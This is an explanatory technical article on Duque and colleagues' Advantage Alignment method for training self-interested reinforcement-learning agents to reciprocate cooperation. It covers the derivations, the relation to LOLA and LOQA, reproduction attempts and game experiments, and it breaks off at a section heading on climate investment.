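# Juan Agustin Duque and Advantage Alignment: training self-interested AI agents to cooperate

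## Duque's research and the problem of cooperation between learning agents

Juan Agustin Duque is a computer scientist who works on multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. He began his doctorate in August 2022 at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and the Université de Montréal, where Aaron Courville advises him. In his CV, he describes his work as designing algorithms that learn "cooperative and non-exploitable behavior in general-sum games", meaning games in which one player's gain is not necessarily another's loss. He previously earned a master's degree at Princeton and an undergraduate degree at Georgia Tech.

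The main result of Duque's doctorate so far is Advantage Alignment, a change to the usual learning rule that leads self-interested agents to reciprocate cooperation and to withhold it from those who exploit them. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) lists its first two authors, Duque and Milad Aghajohari, as equal contributors. The group posted the paper in June 2024, and Duque presented it as a talk at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The method builds on two papers from earlier in 2024, LOQA and Best Response Shaping. Later papers apply it to a climate investment simulation and to language models. Mila's publication list shows the language-model paper as accepted by a journal in November 2026.

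Duque and colleagues worry that AI agents that do exactly what their users want may still come into conflict as each pursues its own interests. The first version of their abstract gave language-model assistants and autonomous vehicles as examples. Their introduction compares the problem to climate change, where each country has reason to put its own growth first and the emissions harm everyone. They see a need for agents that can "autonomously align their interests with one another". Alignment here is a relation between several agents, whereas the more usual sense is an AI system's fit with human values or instructions. The agents must also be able to deal with selfish partners, since an agent that gives way to everybody serves its own user badly. The group therefore looks for training methods that make cooperation serve each agent's own interests.

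In the talk *From Conflict to Cooperation*, Courville (2025) goes further and treats AI alignment in general as managing conflict between plural, sometimes incompatible values. Duque has said less on his own. On his website, he writes that he likes turning theory into practical algorithms, with the aim of helping AI systems reason and coordinate better, and he lists climate policy simulators and negotiation between language models among the applications. His site, his papers and the titles of his talks concern cooperation between agents, not AI takeover or timelines.

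### The prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if all do so. The smallest standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the payoffs below, which the Montreal group later reused. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is the other player's.

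| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gains the agent one point whatever the other player does. The agent gets 0 instead of −1 if the other player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other player defects. The other player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2, when both could have had −1 by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If only one player switches to cooperating, its payoff drops to −3.

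If the same two players meet repeatedly, their incentives change, because a move can now depend on what happened before. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In large games the policy is a neural network, but for a player who remembers only the last round it consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible previous rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a single defection earns one extra point now and loses two in the next round, when the other player retaliates. Foerster and colleagues discounted future reward by a factor of 0.96 per round, so the net result is 1 − 2 × 0.96 = −0.92. Defecting forever is far worse, with a discounted total of −48, compared with −25 for steady cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium too,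 in which each gets −1 a round. By the folk theorem, an old result on repeated games, there are infinitely many other equilibria.

So cooperation is rational in the repeated game, and the problem is how agents learn. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of moves with a positive advantage, where the advantage is how much better or worse an outcome is after a given move than the average expected from that situation. Most games are too large to calculate this exactly, so the agent computes advantages using a critic, a learned estimate of future reward. In this game, suppose that two untrained agents choose by tossing coins. The four outcomes are then equally likely and average −1.5 for each agent, so mutual cooperation has an advantage of +0.5, while defecting on a cooperator has one of +1.5. Averaged over the partner's two possible moves, defection has an advantage of +0.5 and cooperation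 has one of −0.5. The agent therefore shifts towards defection, and it isn't penalised because a partner who tosses coins never retaliates.

The partner is doing the same. Each is a naive learner, an agent that improves its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Once both defect nearly all the time, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets one point less, so both keep defecting. In 50 training runs with pairs of naive learners, Foerster and colleagues got an average of −1.98 a round, which is almost constant mutual defection. Sandholm and Crites had seen Q-learning, an older method, fail in the same way in 1996.

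### Why summed rewards do not help

One obvious remedy is to train every agent on the total reward of all agents, but this leaves them open to exploitation by a selfish partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects and −4 when both do. Cooperating therefore adds a point to the total whatever the partner does, so two agents trained this way learn to cooperate. But retaliating against a defector would lower the total, so they never learn to retaliate, and a selfish partner can keep receiving 0 a round while they receive −3.

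Aghajohari, Cooijmans, Duque and colleagues (2024) argue in *Best Response Shaping* that sharing rewards produces agents that always cooperate, whereas the aim is a policy that gives a self-interested opponent a reason to cooperate. Duque and colleagues later observed selfishly trained agents exploiting agents trained on summed rewards in a bargaining game. This may not matter if a single organisation trains and runs every agent, but it matters a good deal when the agents belong to different users, because any one user could then do better by using a selfish agent.

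Writing tit-for-tat into the agent by hand is also impractical. Defection is a single move in the prisoner's dilemma, but in bargaining or driving it is a pattern spread over many small actions, and someone would have to define it again for each new setting. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that the agent has to learn the reciprocal policy through training.

### LOLA: differentiating through the opponent's learning

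Foerster and colleagues dropped the assumption that the other player's behaviour stays fixed. Their algorithm, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), introduced opponent shaping, which trains an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what other agents learn or do.

Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the parameters of the two policies (the five probabilities, say, or the weights of a network) and $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for the reward that agent 1 can expect. A naive learner adjusts $\theta_1$ in whatever direction increases $V_1$, holding $\theta_2$ fixed. A LOLA agent begins by working out the step that a naive opponent would take next,

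$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the opponent's learning rate and the gradient $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ is the direction in which the opponent's own reward rises fastest. The agent then considers its reward after that step, $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, and adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase this figure in place of the present one. The opponent's step itself depends on $\theta_1$, since what the opponent learns depends on how the agent treats it. LOLA differentiates through that dependence. With a first-order approximation, the update becomes

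$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\right)^{T}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 .$$

The first term is the naive step, of size $\delta$. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the opponent's policy, and the matrix of second derivatives measures how much agent 1 can change the direction of the opponent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's cooperation is worth two points a round to agent 1. A policy that answers cooperation with cooperation makes the opponent learn to cooperate, so the second term moves agent 1 toward such a policy.

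LOLA worked in the small game, where pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so a selfish agent has reason to switch to LOLA. When both used LOLA, each did better still, at −1.04.

Second derivatives, however, take a lot of computation for large networks, and estimates of them from sampled play are noisy. The calculation also requires the opponent's parameters, which a real adversary would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tried inferring them from the opponent's observed moves in the Coin Game, a small grid world where an agent scores by picking up any coin but harms the other player by taking a coin of that player's colour. LOLA agents with full access to the parameters took coins of their own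 colour about 80% of the time. With inferred parameters, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins indiscriminately.

LOLA also has a conceptual flaw. It models the opponent as naive, so two LOLA agents are each wrong about the other. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" in *COLA* (2022), because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Zhao and colleagues proposed POLA in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). It made the approach reliable in the Coin Game but needed many inner optimisation steps for every training step. POLA still looks only a few steps ahead, and Aghajohari and colleagues showed that an opponent searching for its best reply could exploit POLA agents. Their own method, Best Response Shaping, trains the agent against a "detective", a network that approximates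 the best reply to the agent's current policy.

### LOQA: influencing the opponent's action values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found a cheaper route, again with Aghajohari and Duque as equal contributors. LOQA stands for learning with opponent Q-learning awareness, where Q is the action value, the future reward that a player can expect after a given action. The method involves no imagined learning steps. It rests on one assumption about the opponent, that it favours actions of higher value according to the rule

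$$\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q_2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q_2(s,b')},$$

where $\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)$ is the predicted probability that the opponent takes action $b$ in situation $s$. The opponent's action values depend on what the agent does afterwards. By changing its own policy, then, the agent changes those values, and with them the opponent's predicted behaviour.

In the example of the coin-tossing players, when the agent ignores history, cooperating earns the opponent one point less than defecting, and the rule predicts that the opponent cooperates about 27% of the time. If the agent instead copies the opponent's last move, cooperating still loses the opponent a point immediately but earns it two more in the next round, a net gain of 0.92 at the same discount as before. The predicted rate of cooperation rises to about 72%. Since the agent does better when the opponent cooperates, learning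 pushes the agent towards copying.

In the learning rule this appears as one extra term:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\left(\nabla_{\theta_1}\log p_t+\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\hat q_t\right)\right].$$

Here $A_t$ is the agent's advantage in round $t$, $p_t$ is the probability its policy gave to the move it made, and $\hat q_t$ is the probability that the rule above gives to the opponent's move. The first gradient makes the agent's own good moves more likely, and the second does the same for opponent moves that turned out well for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning the second gradient is zero, because the agent treats the opponent's policy as independent of $\theta_1$. LOQA estimates the second gradient from games already played, much as standard methods estimate the first. The agent needs the opponent's action values but can use its own estimate of them.

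Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA agents against copies of themselves, some from earlier in training. In the Coin Game, a trained agent averaged 0.3 against itself, close to the 0.35 of unconditional cooperators, and lost only 0.05 on average to an agent that always defects. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA. The gap widened on larger grids, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate and seldom does so by chance. The authors' strictest standard required agents to cooperate with copies of themselves and resist an agent that always defects. Every LOQA run met it on grids of up to six squares a side, while no POLA run met it on grids larger than three squares a side.

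LOQA needs little computation because it assumes that an opponent acts on its action values, but this assumption also limits the method. Duque, Aghajohari and their colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot handle opponents that act otherwise. It also handles only discrete actions, so it cannot deal with an offer that may take any value on a scale. The same researchers kept the assumption in Advantage Alignment but reduced the extra term to a product of the two players' advantages, which removed the restriction to discrete actions.

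## How Advantage Alignment works and why it favours cooperation

Advantage Alignment rests on two assumptions. Duque and colleagues assume that every agent learns to maximise its own return, and that an opponent picks actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value:

$$\pi_2(b\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q_2(s,b)\big).$$

This is LOQA's rule with one more number, β, which sets how strongly the opponent favours better actions. If one of two actions is worth a point more than the other, the opponent takes it 57% of the time at β = 0.3, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Aghajohari and colleagues compare the rule to Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm whose agents also choose better actions more often without always choosing the best.

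As in LOQA, the agent influences the opponent by changing the value of the opponent's actions, and the opponent responds because it is assumed to maximise its return. A fixed program that always defects meets neither assumption, and nothing the agent does will change its behaviour.

### From the assumptions to the update

LOQA's extra term multiplies the agent's advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the opponent's move. Under the choice rule, that log-probability is

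$$\log\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)=\beta Q_2(s,b)-\log\sum_{b'}\exp\big(\beta Q_2(s,b')\big).$$

The last part is the normalising term, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Duque and colleagues drop it. Their main text calls this an approximation, but with exact advantages it costs nothing on average. The normalising term is the same whichever move the opponent makes, and the agent's advantages in any one situation average zero, so their product averages zero too. Dropping it also removes LOQA's difficulty with continuous actions, for which the sum over $b'$ turns into an integral that nobody can compute at scale. What remains is

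$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(s_t,b_t)\Big],$$

where γ is the discount factor and the superscript 1 marks the agent's own advantage.

The gradient of $Q_2$ measures how much a change in the agent's policy would affect the value of the move the opponent has just made. Duque and colleagues treat the opponent's immediate reward from that move as given, so the agent can affect the value only through its own later moves. According to the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, the agent raises the opponent's future reward by making each later move more or less likely in proportion to $A^2$, the opponent's advantage from that later move.

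Duque and colleagues use only the continuation that actually followed each round, although strictly the agent would have to replay the rest of the game many times from every round and average the results. This shortcut had already worked in LOQA. It gives noisy estimates but needs no extra play.

Each of the agent's advantages is now paired with the opponent's advantages in all later rounds. Sorting the pairs by the later round shows what belongs to each of the agent's own moves, and adding this to the ordinary advantage gives the method's central formula:

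$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,S_t\,A^2_t,\qquad S_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k .$$

The agent then learns in the usual way, using $A^*$ in place of its own advantage. In the derivation, β described the opponent, but in practice it is the alignment weight, which Duque and colleagues set separately for each game, at values from 0.25 to 3.

The discounting inside $S_t$ does not quite follow from these steps. Followed exactly, they leave the past advantages undiscounted, but the published derivation changes the powers of γ when it renumbers the rounds. This matters little because the group's own code used a plain sum of past advantages divided by the round number, which they found worked better.

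Unlike LOLA, Advantage Alignment does not need second derivatives or the opponent's parameters. It does need the opponent's advantages, which the agent estimates by training a second critic on the opponent's rewards. The essay *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* calls this a hidden transparency assumption. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, also object that Advantage Alignment needs information about the opponent at each policy update. The agent needs this information only during training, because the finished policy acts only on its own observations, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. A developer who trains an agent against copies of itself already has all the rewards, but an agent that keeps learning among strangers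 would have to guess theirs.

### What the added term does

The past sum $S_t$ measures how well the agent has done so far, and $A^2_t$ measures how good its current move is for the other player. Their signs give four cases, which Duque and colleagues draw as a two-by-two grid. The names below come from an experiment in which they switched off one case at a time.

| How the agent has fared | Its current move | Effect on that move | Name |
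|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Helps the other | More likely | Cooperative |
| Well | Harms the other | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Badly | Helps the other | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Badly | Harms the other | More likely | Spiteful |

Suppose that cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other player 3, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the values that Duque and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary reinforcement learning would discourage the move, since its advantage to the agent is −1. If the agent's past sum is +2, the new advantage is

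$$-1+0.27\times 2\times 3=+0.62,$$

and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate in that situation. If the past sum is −2, the new advantage is −2.62, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than selfishness alone would.

In effect, $\beta\gamma S_t$ is the weight the agent puts on the other player's gains. It is 0.54 in the good case and −0.54 in the bad one. An agent trained on summed rewards always uses a weight of 1, so it would score the same move at +2 however badly the other player had behaved.

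The past sum contains only the agent's own results, not a record of who cooperated, but in the prisoner's dilemma this is enough to produce something like tit-for-tat. When both players choose by coin toss, the agent's advantage is positive whenever the partner cooperates and negative (−1.5 or −0.5) whenever the partner defects, whatever the agent does. After the partner cooperates, the added term therefore favours moves that help the partner, and after the partner defects, it favours moves that hurt. As in tit-for-tat, the term also pushes an agent that gained by defecting on a cooperator to cooperate next.

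For larger problems, Duque and colleagues put $A^*$ into PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. PPO compares the new probability of a move with the old one and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{r_t A^*_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^*_t\}\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the ratio of new to old probability. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm stops rewarding an increase once a good move has become 20% more likely than before. They call this version Proximal Advantage Alignment, and only the advantage differs from ordinary PPO, so existing training code needs little change.

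With more than two players, the agent multiplies its past sum by the total of everyone else's advantages:

$$A^{i*}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\,\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^i_k\Big)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t .$$

The formula uses a single sum to track how the agent has fared, with no separate sum for each partner. If one player in a group of seven exploits the agent, that sum falls, and the added term then favours moves that hurt any of the other six players. A policy can still learn to tell the players apart from what it observes, but the formula does not direct retaliation at the exploiter.

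### How LOLA and LOQA relate to the formula

Duque and colleagues argue that earlier opponent-shaping methods were, in effect, already multiplying advantages. The argument is strong for LOQA, because their Theorem 2 shows that LOQA's extra term has this form, except that each past advantage carries an extra factor of $1-\tilde\pi_2(b_k\mid s_k)$. Here $\tilde\pi_2$ is LOQA's estimate of how likely the opponent was to make the move it made. If that estimate is 90%, the advantage is multiplied by 0.1. The factor arises because LOQA keeps the normalising term but differentiates only through the value of the action taken.

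Theorem 1 concerns LOLA and is weaker. It rewrites LOLA's correction as

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}d_{\gamma,k-t}\,\gamma^{\,k-t}A^1_k\,A^2_{k-t}\Big)\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where β is now the opponent's learning rate and $d$ measures how often a given situation and pair of moves occurs. This is also a product of the two players' advantages, but from different times. For the agent's move in round 3, counting from round 0, Advantage Alignment multiplies the opponent's advantage in round 3 by the agent's in rounds 0, 1 and 2. LOLA's version multiplies the agent's advantage in round 3 by the opponent's in round 0, then the agent's in round 4 by the opponent's in round 1, and so on.

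The proof also needs a strong assumption. The gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, one for each move in each situation, must have unit length and be orthogonal, so that learning about one move does not affect any other. Neural networks are far from meeting this condition because they use the same weights in every situation. Even a player with a separate probability for each situation cannot meet it exactly, because its probabilities of cooperating and defecting add up to one, which makes their gradients point in opposite directions. The proof also drops some products when it reorders a double sum (over two rounds, it omits the product for both players' second moves), which puts the exact pairing of rounds in doubt. LOLA and Advantage Alignment both rely on how one player's gains relate to the other's, but Theorem 1 does not make them the same algorithm.

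### What happens at a Nash equilibrium

According to Theorem 3, Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, each player uses only its best moves, so all the moves it uses are equally good and have an advantage of zero. The added term is multiplied by these advantages, so it is also zero, and agents already playing an equilibrium stay there.

This applies to permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Only one pair of moves ever occurs and the critics predict its outcome exactly, so both players' advantages are zero, and two agents that always defect will go on defecting under Advantage Alignment. The same applies to two tit-for-tat players, who keep cooperating. So even where the theorem holds, it cannot explain why training ends in cooperation, because Advantage Alignment preserves the bad equilibrium as well as the good one.

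The proof has a gap for equilibria in which players randomise. Its lemma concerns the advantage of a player's own move, averaged over what the others might do. But the update uses the advantage of the joint move both players actually made, which need not be zero.

The game of Chicken is a counterexample that is not in the group's papers. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs that Lee and colleagues use, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. When each driver swerves half the time, swerving and going straight both earn an average of 2, so neither can gain by changing. If they play twice, with policies that can depend on the first round, it is still a Nash equilibrium for both to choose by a fair coin toss in every round.

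Suppose that both swerve in round one. The agent gets 3 when it expected 2, an advantage of +1. If it swerves again in round two, the other driver gets 3 or 4, an average of 3.5, which is 1.5 more than expected. The agent's own advantage from swerving still averages zero, but the added term does not. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 it averages

$$0.27\times(0.9\times 1)\times 1.5\approx +0.36$$

for swerving and −0.36 for going straight. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to swerve after mutual swerving, and the pair leaves the equilibrium.

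The agent's advantages over the four possible first rounds are +1, −1, +2 and −2. They cancel if its policy ignores round one, so the example needs a policy with memory. With memory, the agent learns to swerve more after the other driver has swerved and less after the other has gone straight. The theorem fails because of this reciprocity, which the method is meant to produce. Advantage Alignment therefore does not leave every equilibrium in place, though it does preserve equilibria without randomness.

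### Critics that lag behind

In 2026 the group offered an explanation for the pull toward cooperation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, attribute at least part of it to errors in the critics. Let $b$ be the average of the past sum $S_t$ over the games that the agents play. For two players, the new advantage then splits into

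$$A^*_t=\big(A^1_t+\beta\gamma b\,A^2_t\big)+\beta\gamma\,(S_t-b)\,A^2_t .$$

The bracket puts a constant weight on the other player's advantage, whatever has happened in the game. If $\beta\gamma b=1$, the bracket is the same as the one an agent trained on summed rewards would use. With perfect critics, advantages average zero by definition, so $b$ is zero and the constant weight disappears.

But critics are never perfect during training. A critic learns from past play, so while the policy improves, the critic still predicts the results of a slightly older and worse one. Rewards exceed its predictions, so estimated advantages are positive on average and $b$ is positive. Duque and his co-authors argue that agents therefore begin by partly maximising the total reward, which keeps them away from mutual defection early in training. As the critics become more accurate, $b$ falls towards zero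 and the agents become properly conditional.

The account is plausible for their investment simulation, but they support it with an argument and do not report measuring $b$. With the β of 0.2 and γ of 0.9 used there, $b$ would have to reach about 5.6 to be fully equivalent to summing the rewards, though a smaller value would still help.

The effect also depends on rewards rising. In the prisoner's dilemma, if two agents start by choosing between the two actions with equal odds and drift towards defection, their rewards fall from −1.5 to −2 a round. Their critics then overestimate the rewards, $b$ turns negative, and the constant weight favours harming the other player. The critic's initial prediction matters too. A critic that starts by predicting zero underestimates if all payoffs are positive and overestimates if all are negative, even though adding a constant to every payoff leaves the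 dilemma unchanged. A lagging critic seems more likely to amplify the current trend, whether towards cooperation or defection, than to favour cooperation in particular.

Lag cannot be necessary either. Piche and colleagues trained language models with a version that has no learned critic and whose advantages average zero by construction, so $b$ is zero. Most of their runs still learned to cooperate, while no run with β set to zero did.

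When $b$ is zero, only the conditional part remains, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how that can be enough to favour cooperation. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by one point, and its partner's cooperation raises it by two. At γ = 0.9, cooperating therefore gives the agent a higher return once the partner is at least 56 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects, since 0.9 × 2 × 0.56 is about 1. Above that threshold, the agent's ordinary advantage favours cooperation without the added term. The added term serves to create this difference in the partner's response, and in self-play it does so for both players at once.

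When both players choose by coin toss and β = 0.3, the term is too weak to make cooperation advantageous after a single round. It adds an average of 0.24 to cooperation's advantage of −0.5 if the partner cooperated in the last round, and subtracts as much if the partner defected. Cooperation becomes rarer in both cases, but more slowly after the partner has cooperated, so the policy begins to cooperate more often after cooperation than after defection. If the policy remembers the whole game, the term averages +0.66 after three cooperative rounds in a row, which outweighs the −0.5. With β above about 0.62, one round of cooperation by the partner would be enough.

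Whether the players learn to cooperate then depends on whether the gap becomes wide enough before both defect nearly all the time. Once they do, their advantages shrink towards zero, and so does the added term. Cooperation is more likely if the critic underestimates early on, β is larger or the memory is longer. None of the three theorems shows which equilibrium training will reach, so the claim that it reaches cooperation is based on experiments.

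## Tests in games and in a climate investment simulation

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in four games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a seven-player contest over apples. As in LOQA, they trained the agents, froze their policies and then played them against a range of others. The tests therefore show what sort of policy the training produces, but not whether an agent can get an unfamiliar opponent to cooperate while that opponent is still learning.

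### The prisoner's dilemma

Each game lasted 16 rounds, and the policy was a small recurrent network, so its choices could depend on every earlier round. The agents trained against saved earlier versions of themselves. Averaged over 10 training runs, their probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round were close to those of tit-for-tat.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this. They wanted to enter Advantage Alignment in a tournament against their own method, DUOS, and wrote down in advance what would count as a successful reproduction. The Montreal group had not released its code for the prisoner's dilemma or published the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code with the settings from the Advantage Alignment paper. Three runs used LOLA's payoffs, and three used the same payoffs with 1.5 added to each. Adding 1.5 makes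 the average payoff zero when both players choose at random with equal probability, so a critic that initially predicts zero is right at first. None of the six runs produced the published policy. LOQA passed in one of three runs with its published settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code.

Six runs of a rebuilt program cannot refute the original result, since one missing detail may be enough to make the program fail. When Lee and colleagues built another method, Reciprocator, from its published formula, it failed in all eight runs, but it passed in all eight with the original code. Their copy of LOLA, however, matched its published score (−1.04 a round against −1.06), so they could reproduce at least one older method from its description. The failure also fits the theory, in which the critic's starting point, β and the length of memory all affect whether training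 reaches cooperation. Piche and colleagues report that the Montreal group has since trained language models to cooperate in the same game, so the idea is probably sound, but the published method for small networks does not reliably lead to tit-for-tat.

The choice of training partners may matter as well. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained agents to increase their reward over a series of games, during which a partner may also learn. In exact calculations for the prisoner's dilemma, repeated from 32 random starts, groups of only these agents kept defecting against each other, while groups that also contained naive learners came to cooperate. Recurrent networks that learned from sampled play gave the same result over five runs, with naive learners making up three quarters of the opponents.

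Meulemans and colleagues explain this by two opposing pressures. Against a naive learner, an agent gains by rewarding cooperation a little, so it moves from constant defection to extortion, where the naive partner cooperates more than the agent does. Against another agent of its own kind, extortion fails and cooperation works better. Advantage Alignment agents train only against versions of themselves, so the added term has to supply the reciprocity that naive partners make advantageous in the mixed group. Meulemans and colleagues did not test Advantage Alignment, and nobody has shown that a mixed group would make it more reliable. Their own result is also in doubt, because when Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method, which has no released code, the mixed group scored 0.035 where a pass required 0.5.

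Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment and LOQA out of their tournament, so it doesn't rank either method. It does show how poorly separately trained agents can cooperate, whereas copies of the same agent evidently cooperate much more easily. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points a round, and two copies of DUOS scored 2.93 each. Against other methods, DUOS averaged only 2.18, which was still the best score. M-FOS and Shaper, two methods that learn to shape opponents over many games, scored 1.42 and 1.35 against each other.

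### The Coin Game

Duque and colleagues tested their agents against other researchers' methods in the Coin Game, played on a three-by-three grid. A player earned 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost 3 points. The opponents were LOQA, POLA, M-FOS, a random player and two scripted players, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Agents from ten training runs of each method played agents from ten runs of every other method, for 50 games of 16 moves.

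The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the unconditional cooperator, and the constant defector could not exploit them. They did about as well as LOQA, so the new method's benefit in this game is its simpler formula, not better play. Training took half an hour on one graphics processor.

The group used the plain version of the method here and in the Negotiation Game because it did better than the version built on PPO. In the apple game, the PPO version did better. Since β also differed from game to game, anyone applying the method to a new problem would have to search again for the best version and β.

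### The Negotiation Game

The Negotiation Game has continuous offers, which LOQA could not handle. In the original game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide some items. Each knows only its own values, and neither gets anything unless they agree before time runs out. Duque and colleagues changed all three features. They made the values public, since Advantage Alignment trains a critic on the other player's rewards and would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO. They had both agents propose once, at the same time, and they gave a reward in every round. An agent that asks for $p_a$ of an item, on a scale from 0 to 5, receives

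$$r_a=\frac{p_a\,v_a}{\max(5,\;p_a+p_o)},$$

where $v_a$ is the item's value to the agent and $p_o$ is the other agent's request. If the requests add up to more than 5, the agents share the item in proportion to them. If they add up to less, part of the item goes to waste. Without the 5 in the denominator, two requests of 1 would have the same result as two requests of 5.

Each item was worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. The scripted cooperator asked for 5 of an item it valued more and 1 of an item it valued less, while the scripted defector always asked for 5. With two items, one more valuable to each agent, the formula gives the following payoffs, with the agent's own payoff listed first.

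| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| **Agent defects** | 4.67, 2.67 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 0.33, while the other agent loses 1.67. The game is played over repeated rounds and the agents see the previous proposals, so they can respond to each other.

Selfish PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other, but the selfish ones exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did reasonably well against the agent that always defected. In the sample games they began by defecting and moved towards cooperation over several rounds, whereas tit-for-tat starts by cooperating. Two cautious agents can reach cooperation this way, but a partner that judged them on the first few rounds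 would mistake them for defectors.

Training became unstable, apparently once the agents' proposals clustered near the maximum of 5, so the group used the checkpoint with the best return instead of the final policies. The result therefore shows that training can find such a policy, but not that it will stay there. Their claim to the state of the art in this game is also based on few comparisons, with only two PPO variants and two scripted players. And because the values were public, the agents never had to work out what the other side wanted, which is much of the difficulty in real bargaining.

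### Commons Harvest and the effect of β

Commons Harvest Open belongs to Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents. Seven agents gather apples from six bushes and earn a point for each apple. A picked apple is more likely to grow back if there are others nearby, and it never grows back if there are none. Everyone gains if everyone leaves some apples on each bush, but the apples one agent leaves may just be taken by others. The agents see the area around them as raw pixels and can zap each other.

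In training, five copies of the current agent played alongside two earlier versions. In the evaluation, five copies played with two exploiters that ate without restraint. The score is the average return of the five copies, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and a long-trained selfish agent gets 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on average, and the next best method scored 0.94. Advantage Alignment led in both evaluation scenarios, by 1.78 to 1.15 and 1.48 to 0.94. The comparison included PPO with summed rewards and prosocial versions of Melting Pot's baselines.

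The score belongs to the best of 10 training runs, which Duque and colleagues then evaluated 100 times. This follows the rules of a Melting Pot contest, but it leaves open how a typical run would do. They also trained 10 runs at each of three values of β, and the three groups behaved quite differently:

- With β at 0.5, most runs ended in greed, with agents eating apples as fast as they could.
- With β at 1, agents guarded a bush each, ate from it with moderate restraint and zapped anyone who came near. This policy got the 1.63.
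- With β at 2, most runs settled into fixed rounds, with agents eating only some of the apples on each bush. It had the highest total return when all the agents behaved this way, but greedy agents could exploit it, and it did badly in the evaluation.

The winning policy is hard to call cooperative. Most people would use that word for the policy at β = 2, which lost. The winning policy's guards preserve the bushes by keeping others out, and they zap well-behaved neighbours as readily as exploiters. This looks more like defending private property than like tit-for-tat, which would leave a restrained neighbour alone. The scoring favours the guards because the five copies are not penalised for apples that the two exploiters fail to get.

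This may be partly because the formula does not direct retaliation at the player responsible. No value of β that the group tried produced agents that were both generous to each other and safe from exploiters, although results in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game had given reason to expect both. A developer who sets β is therefore choosing between kinds of social behaviour, and the right choice depends on who else will be in the environment.

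### Climate investment

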